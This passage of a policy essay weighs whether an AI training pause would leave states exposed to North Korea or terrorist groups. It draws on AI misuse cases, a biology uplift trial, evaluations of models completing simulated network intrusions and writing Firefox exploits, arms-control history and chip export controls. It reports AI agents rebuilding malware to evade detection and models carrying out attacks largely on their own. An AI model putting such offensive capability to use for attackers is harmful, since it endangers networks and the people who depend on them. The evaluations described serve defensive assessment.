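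On 1 January 2025 an American soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself and blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers gave information already public on the internet and included warnings. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four others. According to a federal complaint against his alleged supplier, the bomber had consulted an unnamed AI chat program.

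In both bombings the men used a chatbot in place of a search engine. It may have saved them some time or kept them from a mistake that would have stopped the attack, but we can't tell which from the record. All three used consumer products of their day, two of them years behind the current frontier, so a pause beginning now would not have kept those tools from anyone.

### How far to trust the case reports

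These accounts could understate the use of AI or overstate its importance. They can miss some uses because each AI company sees only its own customers and catches the careless ones more easily. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own server leaves no record with any AI company. Investigators often have to infer AI's involvement from a document's metadata or the style of some code, and they can be wrong about both that and who was behind an attack.

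However, Anthropic selects the most notable and novel cases and says that they are not typical. Microsoft sells security products, and its reports recommend some of them. Neither fact makes the findings false, but the published cases together give an impression of AI at its most useful to attackers, because they leave out the failures and routine requests.

The most important limitation of case reports is that they don't show what attackers would have achieved without AI. Contagious Interview had 140 victims even though the group lost its accounts and didn't use Claude. If the group had used Claude, those victims would have looked like the result of AI.

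### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

A trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, included a control group, which the case reports lack. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025. Over the summer of 2025, both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that served as a harmless stand-in for making a virus.

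Very few people in either group finished the core sequence:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

AI gave no measurable advantage on the main outcome. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a large one.

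The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. A rough calculation from the numbers in the table gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in completion rates, from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher. An increase of 6 points would nearly double the completion rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true doubling.

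The result is mildly reassuring about terrorist cells. These novices had a working laboratory, legal supplies and no police to fear, and about 94 per cent of them still failed. Making and spreading a weapon is also much harder than completing the harmless tasks they were given. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained scientists and plenty of money, failed to do it. But a cell could spend longer than one summer, its members could work together, and it would need to succeed only once.

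The trial's results barely apply to a state programme, because North Korea does not rely on novices and a trained biologist asks a model for different help. Anthropic describes five cases of working scientists, in countries it did not name, who used Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. It does not claim that any of them meant harm. In one case, Anthropic's filters limited a researcher working on a dangerous influenza virus to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another, a scientist used a much newer model, Opus 5, to draft an entire research proposal in about an hour.

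The models in the trial are also out of date. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial using 2026 models. If a new trial found a large effect, a pause starting now would be too late to prevent that effect, but it could stop it from growing.

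### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI has tested newer models on hacking, mainly with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. With the same computation, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. In April 2026, with much more computation, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did so too. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) notes that a model that finishes controls the main server and every account on the network.

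These are large gains in under two years, but the tests measure what a model can do almost alone. The institute has not compared people who had the model with people who did not, so the tests do not measure uplift. The biology trial did measure uplift, but with models that are now old.

The simulated network also had no defenders, so an agent could make any amount of noise without losing its access. Because tools such as ARTEX are noisy, the results could be very different against a bank with a good security team, though they would differ much less against a small hospital with no security staff on duty at night.

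A state service such as North Korea's already has people who can break into a company's network, so a model that does the same job lets it attack many more companies at once and frees its best hackers to work on the most valuable ones. The same model would make a larger difference to a terrorist cell with no hackers, because it would supply a skill the cell lacks. But an intrusion into an office network kills nobody, and most terrorist groups want casualties or spectacle. Attacks on hospitals or power supplies would be the exception. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Cloud Security Alliance found that ARTEX already lets criminals with few resources carry out complex attacks. Terrorists could presumably do the same.

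### Whether better models would have stopped the attacks

Even if AI does help attackers, at least in hacking, the premise still requires that continued progress would have protected their victims. It is hard to see how it would have in most of the cases above. An employer can expose a false IT worker by checking his identity properly. The ARTEX campaigns relied on weak passwords and on secret keys that people had left in public code, both of which a company can fix without AI.

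Microsoft employs testers who break into systems to find their weaknesses. Writing about how companies manage accounts and permissions, they said, "Most of what we exploit there has nothing to do with AI", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*. They blamed companies that give too many accounts permanent access.

Newer models do make a difference with flaws that nobody has found yet. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about a dozen large companies and organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, before any public release. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. OpenAI had begun a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February for security professionals who could prove their identity.

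The clearest measured result comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Early in the year, the AI model Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 for a single release in April. The two searches differed in scope, so the figures are not a precise comparison of the models. Still, a pause that began in February would have left many of the 271 flaws in place for longer. Mozilla's developers said an elite human researcher could have found every flaw they had seen, but few such researchers exist and their time is expensive.

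Mythos Preview's work for Mozilla is the strongest evidence for the claim that a pause gives up defensive tools. The model also provides the strongest evidence for the reply, which is that attackers could have used the same abilities. When Anthropic asked its models to turn flaws in Firefox into working attacks, the earlier Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

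Early access decides who gets to use the ability first, and so far it seems to have worked reasonably well. In its reports on the period to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or with Fable, a related model. It did find criminals trying to gain access. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with the stated aim of reaching an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and the advantage of early access lasts only until somebody publishes an open-weight model that is as good.

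Glasswing's published results are counts of flaws found and fixed. They show that defenders did useful work, but not how many attacks that work prevented. Estimating that would require comparing break-ins at organisations that had early access with those at similar organisations that did not.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

After defenders find a flaw, it still has to be repaired, and every user has to install the repair. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, more than 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired. Microsoft's annual report on digital defence suggests this is a general problem. According to Help Net Security, the typical time between the discovery of a flaw in the wild and a working attack has fallen to well below 24 hours, and the number of catalogued flaws was on track to reach a record 72,000 in 2026. Microsoft expects known but unrepaired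 flaws to pile up for several years.

If repair is the slow step, a better model can make the backlog longer. Take an invented software company. Its products contain 1,000 flaws that today's best model can find. It repairs 100 a month, and its new code adds 20. Without a pause, a better model appears in the fourth month and another in the eighth, and each brings 400 more flaws within reach:

| Flaws that the best model can find | With a pause | Without a pause |
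|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Month 4 | 680 | 1,080 |
| Month 8 | 360 | 1,160 |
| Month 12 | 40 | 840 |

Under the pause, the company nearly clears its backlog within a year. Without one, it would have to repair about 167 flaws a month to do the same.

Better models might help defenders repair software flaws. In a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. The models those systems used are now more than a year old, so existing models can write many repairs, and companies could keep using them during a pause. Testing a repair and getting millions of users to install it depend less on how capable the model is.

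The example leaves out the risk that someone builds a better model during a pause. The 800 extra flaws are in the software whether or not there is a pause, but today's models can't find them. If China ignored the pause and built a model that could, its hackers could find all 800 while the company knew of none. The argument that a pause disarms defenders is therefore a serious one when the attacker is China. North Korea has no comparable way to get ahead. It would be searching the same shrinking set of flaws as the defenders, with the same models or weaker ones.

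Defenders have some advantages when both sides use equally capable models. A company can search its own code for flaws before selling it, including parts that outsiders cannot see, and one fix protects every customer who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the company missed, and can also exploit old equipment that nobody fixes any more.

Even if a pause stopped AI models from improving, their speed could shift the balance towards attackers. Anthropic describes Russian spies whose AI agents watched for signs that security software had detected their tools, then rebuilt the tools until they went undetected. Identifying a piece of malicious software used to gain defenders weeks, but against this group it may gain them almost no time. Microsoft says defenders should invest in AI that works as fast as the attackers' AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The spies used Claude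 models already on the market, which defenders can also buy.

The argument for better models is weaker in biology than in software. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but a new vaccine needs trials and factories, however quickly a model designs it. The defences Toner recommends, such as stockpiling masks and checking DNA orders, don't depend on the next model. A pause could delay some useful drugs and vaccines, but it would give governments more time to put those defences in place before a model appears that substantially helps someone trying to start an epidemic.

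## Past arms control with a state that cheated or a group outside the law

Governments have limited weapons before, knowing that somebody might refuse or cheat. Four cases resemble a pause that North Korea or a terrorist group ignores: the nuclear treaty that North Korea joined and then left, the American decision to give up biological weapons, the halt in nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, and the attacks by the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Somebody broke or ignored the rules in all four, so they can't be used to estimate how often agreements hold. But they show what the violator gained, what the others lost by keeping to the rules, and what those others had kept in reserve.

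### North Korea joins the nuclear treaty and leaves it

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, though they promise to work towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

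North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, in return for a Soviet promise of power reactors, but did not let inspectors check its material until 1992. The inspectors' samples showed that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs.

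The freeze lasted about eight years. It kept 8,000 used fuel rods, with enough plutonium for four or five bombs, under seal. It also stopped work on two larger reactors that could have produced up to 300 kilograms of plutonium a year. The rods later yielded 25 to 30 kilograms, or about six kilograms per bomb. At that rate, the unfinished reactors could have supplied up to around 50 bombs a year. North Korea may have about that many in total today, according to *North Korea Rejects Talks With South Korea, Seeks Them With U.S* (Davenport, 2025).

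The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea removed the inspectors' equipment within three days and left the treaty in January 2003. By the end of June it had extracted the plutonium from the rods, and it tested its first bomb in October 2006.

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, defends the treaty on the grounds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections. This slightly overstates the treaty's success, because North Korea ran its reactor and extracted plutonium from the fuel while it was a member.

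So North Korea got the bomb, and Kim Jong Un told his parliament in September 2025 that he would "never ever" give it up. South Korea and Japan lost the most, because they had renounced nuclear weapons and now live next to a country that has them. The United States had given up nothing, and its promise to defend both allies still stands. In CSIS's *Not a Time for Arms Control With North Korea*, Ho-Young Ahn, a former South Korean ambassador to Washington, argues that the North is deterred today by that promise and by sanctions, which have cut its real income by an estimated 15 per cent.

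But the reserve belongs to an ally, the United States, and many South Koreans are no longer sure of it. According to the Free Beacon article that opposes a pause, an overwhelming majority of South Koreans want their own bomb. Smaller countries in an allied AI pause would depend on the United States in a similar way.

### What the nuclear treaty achieved

The Free Beacon uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its main precedent against an AI agreement. There were five recognised nuclear states when the treaty was ratified, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. Sokolski (2021), who is more sympathetic to the treaty, also counts four nuclear states outside it: Israel, Pakistan, India and North Korea.

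Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel had probably built its first weapons by 1967, before the treaty took effect. North Korea is the only member that left and built a bomb. The treaty still fails to bind states that stay out, which is the problem that objectors to a pause raise.

The treaty looks more successful when compared with what people expected in the 1960s. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes President Kennedy's forecasts from March 1963, and *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (Carnegie Endowment, 2003) includes an earlier one. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* (Asterisk) gives the list drawn up by Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara. *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* (The National Interest) adds a survey of experts from 2004 and 2005.

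| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy in 1960, for 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 countries with a nuclear capacity | 5 |
| McNamara in 1963, for 1973 | 8 new nuclear states | 2 (China and, probably, Israel) |
| Kennedy in 1963, for 1975 | 15 or 20 nuclear states | 7, counting Israel and India |
| Experts in 2004–05, for 2016 | up to 7 new nuclear states | none, or 1 if North Korea counts as new |

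Part of the gap between forecast and outcome in the table is forecasting error, for which the treaty deserves no credit. Kennedy said in 1963 that his forecast would come true "unless we are successful" in the negotiations of the time (Time, *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*), so a defender of the treaty could attribute the whole gap to the success of governments. But the experts in the last row knew about the treaty and still expected too many new nuclear states. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of such forecasts and found them far too pessimistic on the whole. The early forecasters had looked mainly at which countries could build a bomb and too little at which wanted one.

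Statistics might separate a treaty's effect from countries' existing lack of interest in the bomb, but countries choose whether to join, which creates a problem called selection. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries want the bomb and 80 do not. If the 80 join a treaty and the 20 stay out, no member builds a bomb, even though the treaty has changed nothing. Selection can also work the other way, because a country that wants a bomb may join under pressure and then find it hard to leave.

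In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from differences between the countries that joined and those that didn't. They treated each country in each year as a separate case and matched cases inside the treaty with very similar ones outside it, on characteristics that included how likely a country in that position was to ratify. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members.

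If those small yearly chances applied independently for two decades, about 20 per cent of members and 75 per cent of non-members would pursue a bomb at some point. The real chances are not independent, because a country with no interest in the bomb this year will probably have none next year. These totals therefore only give a sense of scale.

Matching can balance only the characteristics that researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has a strong incentive to look like one that doesn't. According to CSIS, such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the finding, but nobody can rule them out. Of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

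The Free Beacon instead credits American power, arguing that most allies stopped short of a bomb because they believed the United States would defend them. This argument has considerable merit, but both explanations can be true. CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* describes treaties, security commitments to allies and penalties for those who get caught as parts of one framework. Governments learned from the inspections whom to penalise. The United States also worked with the Soviet Union on the treaty, in what Asterisk calls a tacit partnership, after China's first test in 1964 alarmed them both.

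The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably reduced the number of states that tried to build a bomb, though nobody can measure well by how much. But the objection to a pause is about those that would not comply, and a treaty can hold back most countries while failing to stop the most determined one. Even then, it leaves fewer countries to watch.

### Giving up biological weapons first

The United States once gave up a whole class of weapons unilaterally. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that it would give up biological weapons, and by 1973 it had destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, extended the ban to every state that joined but did not provide for inspectors.

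The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention at once. About a year later, its leaders secretly approved a large expansion of their biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made medicines. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government raised its suspicions the next year, but scientists disagreed about the evidence for more than a decade. The Soviet biological weapons programme came to light only because Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

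The Soviet Union gained little from all this effort, as far as anyone can tell. A government can't threaten others with a weapon it denies having. There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union used the expanded arsenal in war, and the known victims were its own citizens.

The American loss is harder to judge. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons were slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that perfecting them would mostly help poorer countries, which could copy them cheaply. Giving up the arsenal was therefore no great sacrifice, and the larger danger was not knowing what a Soviet attack might involve. Soviet scientists were breeding strains to resist antibiotics, and in a war American doctors might have treated infections with drugs that did not work. That war never came, perhaps partly because Nixon kept the nuclear arsenal. He reportedly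 told his speechwriter William Safire that "we'll nuke 'em" if anyone used germs against the United States.

An American germ arsenal probably would not have held the Soviet programme back. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the Soviets could not confirm that the United States was complying.

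The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents stop. The biological weapons convention fits this pattern fairly well, since the United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation in 1980 but stayed in. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles fits too. American officials publicly accused Russia of breaking it in 2014, and the United States left only in 2019. But leaving the biological weapons convention would have freed the United States to build a weapon it did not want. The next AI model would be very valuable, so reacting slowly to violations of a pause would do more harm.

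### A halt in nuclear testing that lasted three years

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each declared its own halt, without a treaty or inspections. All three could keep manufacturing the designs they had already tested, and the American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,000 in 1961. A ban on training new AI models could similarly leave companies free to run more copies of their existing ones.

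France, which had not yet tested a bomb, refused to wait. It exploded its first in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more over the next fourteen months, while the other countries continued to observe the halt.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. Over about two months it set off more than 50, including the largest ever exploded. A series of that size takes months to prepare, yet the announcement surprised the American government. Soviet leaders named the French tests among their reasons. That was probably a pretext, but a small holdout allied with one side can always give the other side such a pretext.

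The Soviet Union gained data on new warheads and a head start of some months. The United States carried out an underground test two weeks later, but did not begin its own large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962, partly because it had let its ability to run them decline. The American arsenal was still several times the size of the Soviet one, and the head start does not appear to have decided any crisis. But the episode hurt trust, and Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

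In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a test ban that left out underground tests, the kind that required inspectors. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Washington wanted seven. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the three original parties still kept to the treaty. These two weaker holdouts did not bring down the limit between the great powers, although a great power had brought down an earlier one.

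Before the Senate voted on the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for vigorous underground testing, well-funded weapons laboratories, better detection and a standing ability to resume atmospheric tests. President Kennedy agreed to these requests.

Such a reserve decays if nobody uses it. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. The law requires it to be able to do so within 24 to 36 months, but the old test teams have dispersed and much of their equipment no longer works. If a country paused AI training, its reserve would decay more slowly because its engineers would still run large data centres every day, but they would lose practice at training very large models.

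*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists the 1958 halt to nuclear testing among temporary bans that governments later made permanent, and warns that the same might happen to an AI pause. The example is somewhat weak because the halt ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, almost two years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the laws that followed

Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members and, by most outside estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars in assets. It recruited young scientists and bought equipment and chemicals through front companies, much of it legally.

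Aum Shinrikyo's biologists failed to produce a working weapon. They tried to spread botulinum toxin in Tokyo in 1990, and in 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in the city. The anthrax was a veterinary vaccine strain that is harmless to people, so nobody caught the disease, and for years nobody outside the cult knew there had been an attack.

Chemists in the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, a nerve gas, and members released it in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 members carried plastic bags of impure sarin on to the Tokyo underground and pierced them with umbrellas. At least 13 people died and thousands went to hospital. The sect had built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked as planned.

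Aum gained nothing from the attacks. Police raided its compounds within two days, and the state later executed its leader and twelve followers. The weapons Japan had given up would not have helped, since a chemical arsenal does not deter people who expect the end of the world. Protection depended on the police, who acted late. Traces of sarin had turned up near one of the sect's compounds months before the Tokyo attack, but officials were wary of investigating a religious organisation.

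Arms control has since dealt with such groups by binding the states they live in. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member to criminalize the activities it bans for everyone on its territory and to track the chemicals used to make such weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every UN member, including those outside the weapons treaties, to give no help to non-state groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such attempts, and to guard materials and control exports. The resolution created a committee to review governments' reports but did not provide for inspectors.

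It is hard to say how much these laws have prevented. They can be enforced only where a government is in control. Islamic State made mustard gas in parts of Iraq and Syria that neither government controlled, and investigators for the UN and the chemical weapons agency concluded that it used the gas in a Syrian town in 2015. A supplier's own staff can also get around the laws. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist in the US Army's own defensive programme. He would have had the right strain and years of practice, which Aum's biologists lacked.

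A pause could follow Resolution 1540 by making each government responsible for the laboratories and data centres on its territory. That would cover training and closed models, but not model weights that people have already downloaded.

### Why inspections are so rare

The cases differ a great deal in how soon anyone noticed:

| Violation | Time before others knew | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
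| North Korea's undeclared plutonium, from 1989 | about 3 years | inspectors' samples |
| Soviet biological programme, from 1973 | about 16 years | a defector |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1961 | none, though preparations took months | an announcement, then the explosions |
| Aum's sarin, from late 1993 | about a year | chemical traces in the soil |

Most arms agreements have not included inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why with a model of two states, one that might arm and a second that monitors it. A deal saves both the cost of an arms race, but it holds only if the second state has a good enough chance of catching the first if it cheats. What the second state learns about the first's weapons may also show it where to strike. The two states cannot reach a deal if every arrangement open enough to reassure the second would leave the first too exposed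 to attack.

When the watcher relies only on its own spies and satellites, the condition for a deal is roughly

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here S is the value the deal saves, λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance of detecting one that has not yet succeeded, G is what success is worth compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the temptation. The full version also discounts later payoffs.

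For example, if S is 10, λ is 10 per cent, k is 1 and G is 70, the temptation is 6 and τ must be at least 56 per cent. If satellites and spies provide a τ of only 30 per cent, the deal needs inspectors, and it fails if the inspectors would learn too much.

Iraq largely complied with arms control but could not safely show it, and the result was a war. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspections until the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, the United States was backing plots against him, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he had something to hide.

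Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without using inspectors, because battleships take years to build in plain view. They never agreed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain also resisted inspections for fear of revealing how weak its forces were. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in which they found this trade-off between verification and security account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries.

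Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, adds that monitoring a state's weapons without making it less secure is harder when its forces are small. An inspector who located North Korea's 50 warheads would also have produced a list of targets for an attack. For that reason alone, North Korea is unlikely to let foreigners inspect its military computing centres under an AI agreement.

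The model is also a reason to worry less about North Korea for now. If its chance of secretly training a frontier AI model were 1 per cent in a period instead of 10, and the other numbers stayed the same, its expected gain would be 0.7, less than the cost of 1, so it would not try and nobody would need to watch it. Cheaper chips or more efficient training would raise that chance.

### Where AI resembles these cases and where it does not

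AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. This may well be right as advice on institutions. Past arms control cases can still help show what those who comply lose when someone cheats, provided the comparison accounts for how those cases differ from AI.

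AI differs from nuclear weapons most plainly in how it spreads. North Korea's fuel rods held enough plutonium for only a handful of bombs, and each further bomb took more fuel and reactor time. A state that secretly trained a better model could give copies to all its allies and clients. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden training run after somebody has copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for sixteen years, and a forbidden training run would have to be detected far sooner.

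A copied AI model can only advise a terrorist group, which still has to make and deliver the weapon. Aum Shinrikyo's problems with its sarin factory and the plastic bags it used to release the gas came from poor engineering and lack of nerve as much as from lack of knowledge. But a well-informed adviser might catch a mistake like its use of a harmless anthrax strain, so Aum's failures are less reassuring now than they were in 1995.

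AI is harder to give up than biological weapons because it has civilian uses. The weapons Nixon gave up had no commercial market, whereas a country that pauses AI forgoes better medicines and software along with military advantage, and its own companies will press it to resume. Civilian uses also make cheating harder to detect. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley applies their work to AI by contrasting missile silos, which are fixed and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. He places large training clusters between the two, because they are industrial sites that use a lot of power, but it may be hard to tell permitted work from forbidden work from outside. A training ban would thus be easier to verify than the biological convention and harder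 to verify than a ban on atmospheric tests.

A cheater's lead in AI could also grow over time if its AI sped up further AI research. By contrast, Soviet anthrax did not help Soviet scientists invent the next disease, and a country with 22,000 warheads gains little from another thousand. The United States took almost eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union unexpectedly resumed its own, and suffered little from the delay. If automated research let a cheating rival work at three times the normal pace, the rival would make about two years' worth of normal progress in that time.

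A compounding lead raises G, the value of success in Coe and Vaynman's condition. With the other numbers as before, raising G from 70 to 90 lifts the necessary chance of detection from 56 to 78 per cent. At 110 detection must be certain, and above that no amount of monitoring is enough. Daley likewise thinks a leader who expects a lasting monopoly would have no reason to accept monitoring. This is a weakness in any pause agreement with China, but it matters much less with North Korea, which lacks the chips to turn a stolen model into a growing lead.

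Mahmood (2026) argues in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that inequality is itself an obstacle. He claims that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms was either between equals or came after one side concluded it could not win. The nuclear treaty had many more parties, but it was openly unequal, and nearly every country joined. The Soviet Union also joined the 1963 test ban when it had far fewer warheads than the United States. A training pause, like the nuclear treaty, would let the leaders keep what they have, and countries without frontier models would no doubt repeat Argentina's complaint.

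The feature of past arms control that best applies to an AI pause is that compliant states kept other weapons in reserve. The United States gave up biological weapons and, for a time, nuclear tests, but it never gave up the nuclear arsenal that made attacking it suicidal. A pause would leave that arsenal in place, along with existing models and the chips to resume training. A holdout with a somewhat better model would still have to fear retaliation for a large attack, unless its AI became able to disable nuclear forces.

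Nuclear weapons do little to deter smaller attacks. They have not stopped North Korea from robbing cryptocurrency exchanges, and they did not deter Aum. To defend against such attacks, a pausing country would depend on its police, intelligence services and computer security, all of which it could keep improving during a pause.

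## Proposals to deny holdouts the chips and to detect secret training

North Korea would probably need thousands of modern chips to train a frontier model in secret, and it cannot make them. Other governments can try to keep those chips away from it and look for any large collection of chips that reaches it anyway. AI chips are easier to withhold than most goods because very few companies can make them.

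### The chip supply chain

A chip factory uses light to print circuits on to silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes every machine that prints with it. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for mirrors. Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, three Berkeley professors who helped to write a proposal for a pause, note in Mint that the EUV machines travel in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

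TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the logic chip. No other company can match TSMC's scale in advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the logic chip.

Limiting the supply of memory and packaging may work better than limiting the processors themselves. *Measured from the feed* (2026) cites an estimate that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. A limit on packaging and memory would therefore sharply restrict AI chips without affecting most phone and laptop processors.

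A few governments acting together could cut off the world's supply of new AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that a complete halt is feasible in the worst case, and that nobody today could build a secret factory for frontier chips because such a factory would be too large and complex. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* points out that the Dutch government already requires permits to export EUV machines, and says the machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan.

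But none of this affects the chips that companies have already sold.

### How far China can supply itself

China has come closest to building the whole chip supply chain at home, because American and allied export controls have shut it out of parts of the foreign supply chain. Fithian told Nautilus that China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components.

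Accounts differ on how much Chinese developers rely on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reported that strong Chinese models had begun to run on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, and that developers were starting to train some models on domestic chips too. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and could record only one notable laboratory using Huawei's Ascend chips: Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models. That same month, Jordamøn (2026) wrote that Huawei's chips were entering mass production and that China's most capable laboratory was launching frontier models on Chinese chips.

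These accounts can all be true. A company can train a model on Nvidia chips and serve it to customers on Huawei chips, and a company that trains on Huawei chips doesn't have to disclose it. Together, the accounts suggest that China can run its models on its own chips more easily than it can train them on those chips.

An embargo on AI chips for North Korea works only as long as China wants it to, because even China's modest chip industry could supply a large training run. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though other estimates were higher. Repeating Grok 4's training over two years would take 14,000 H100s, or roughly 17,500 of Huawei's best chips at the time, about 9 per cent of the official's figure. China can make that many without ASML's newest machines. Chinese companies would miss them badly, but the government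 could spare them.

### The chips that get through

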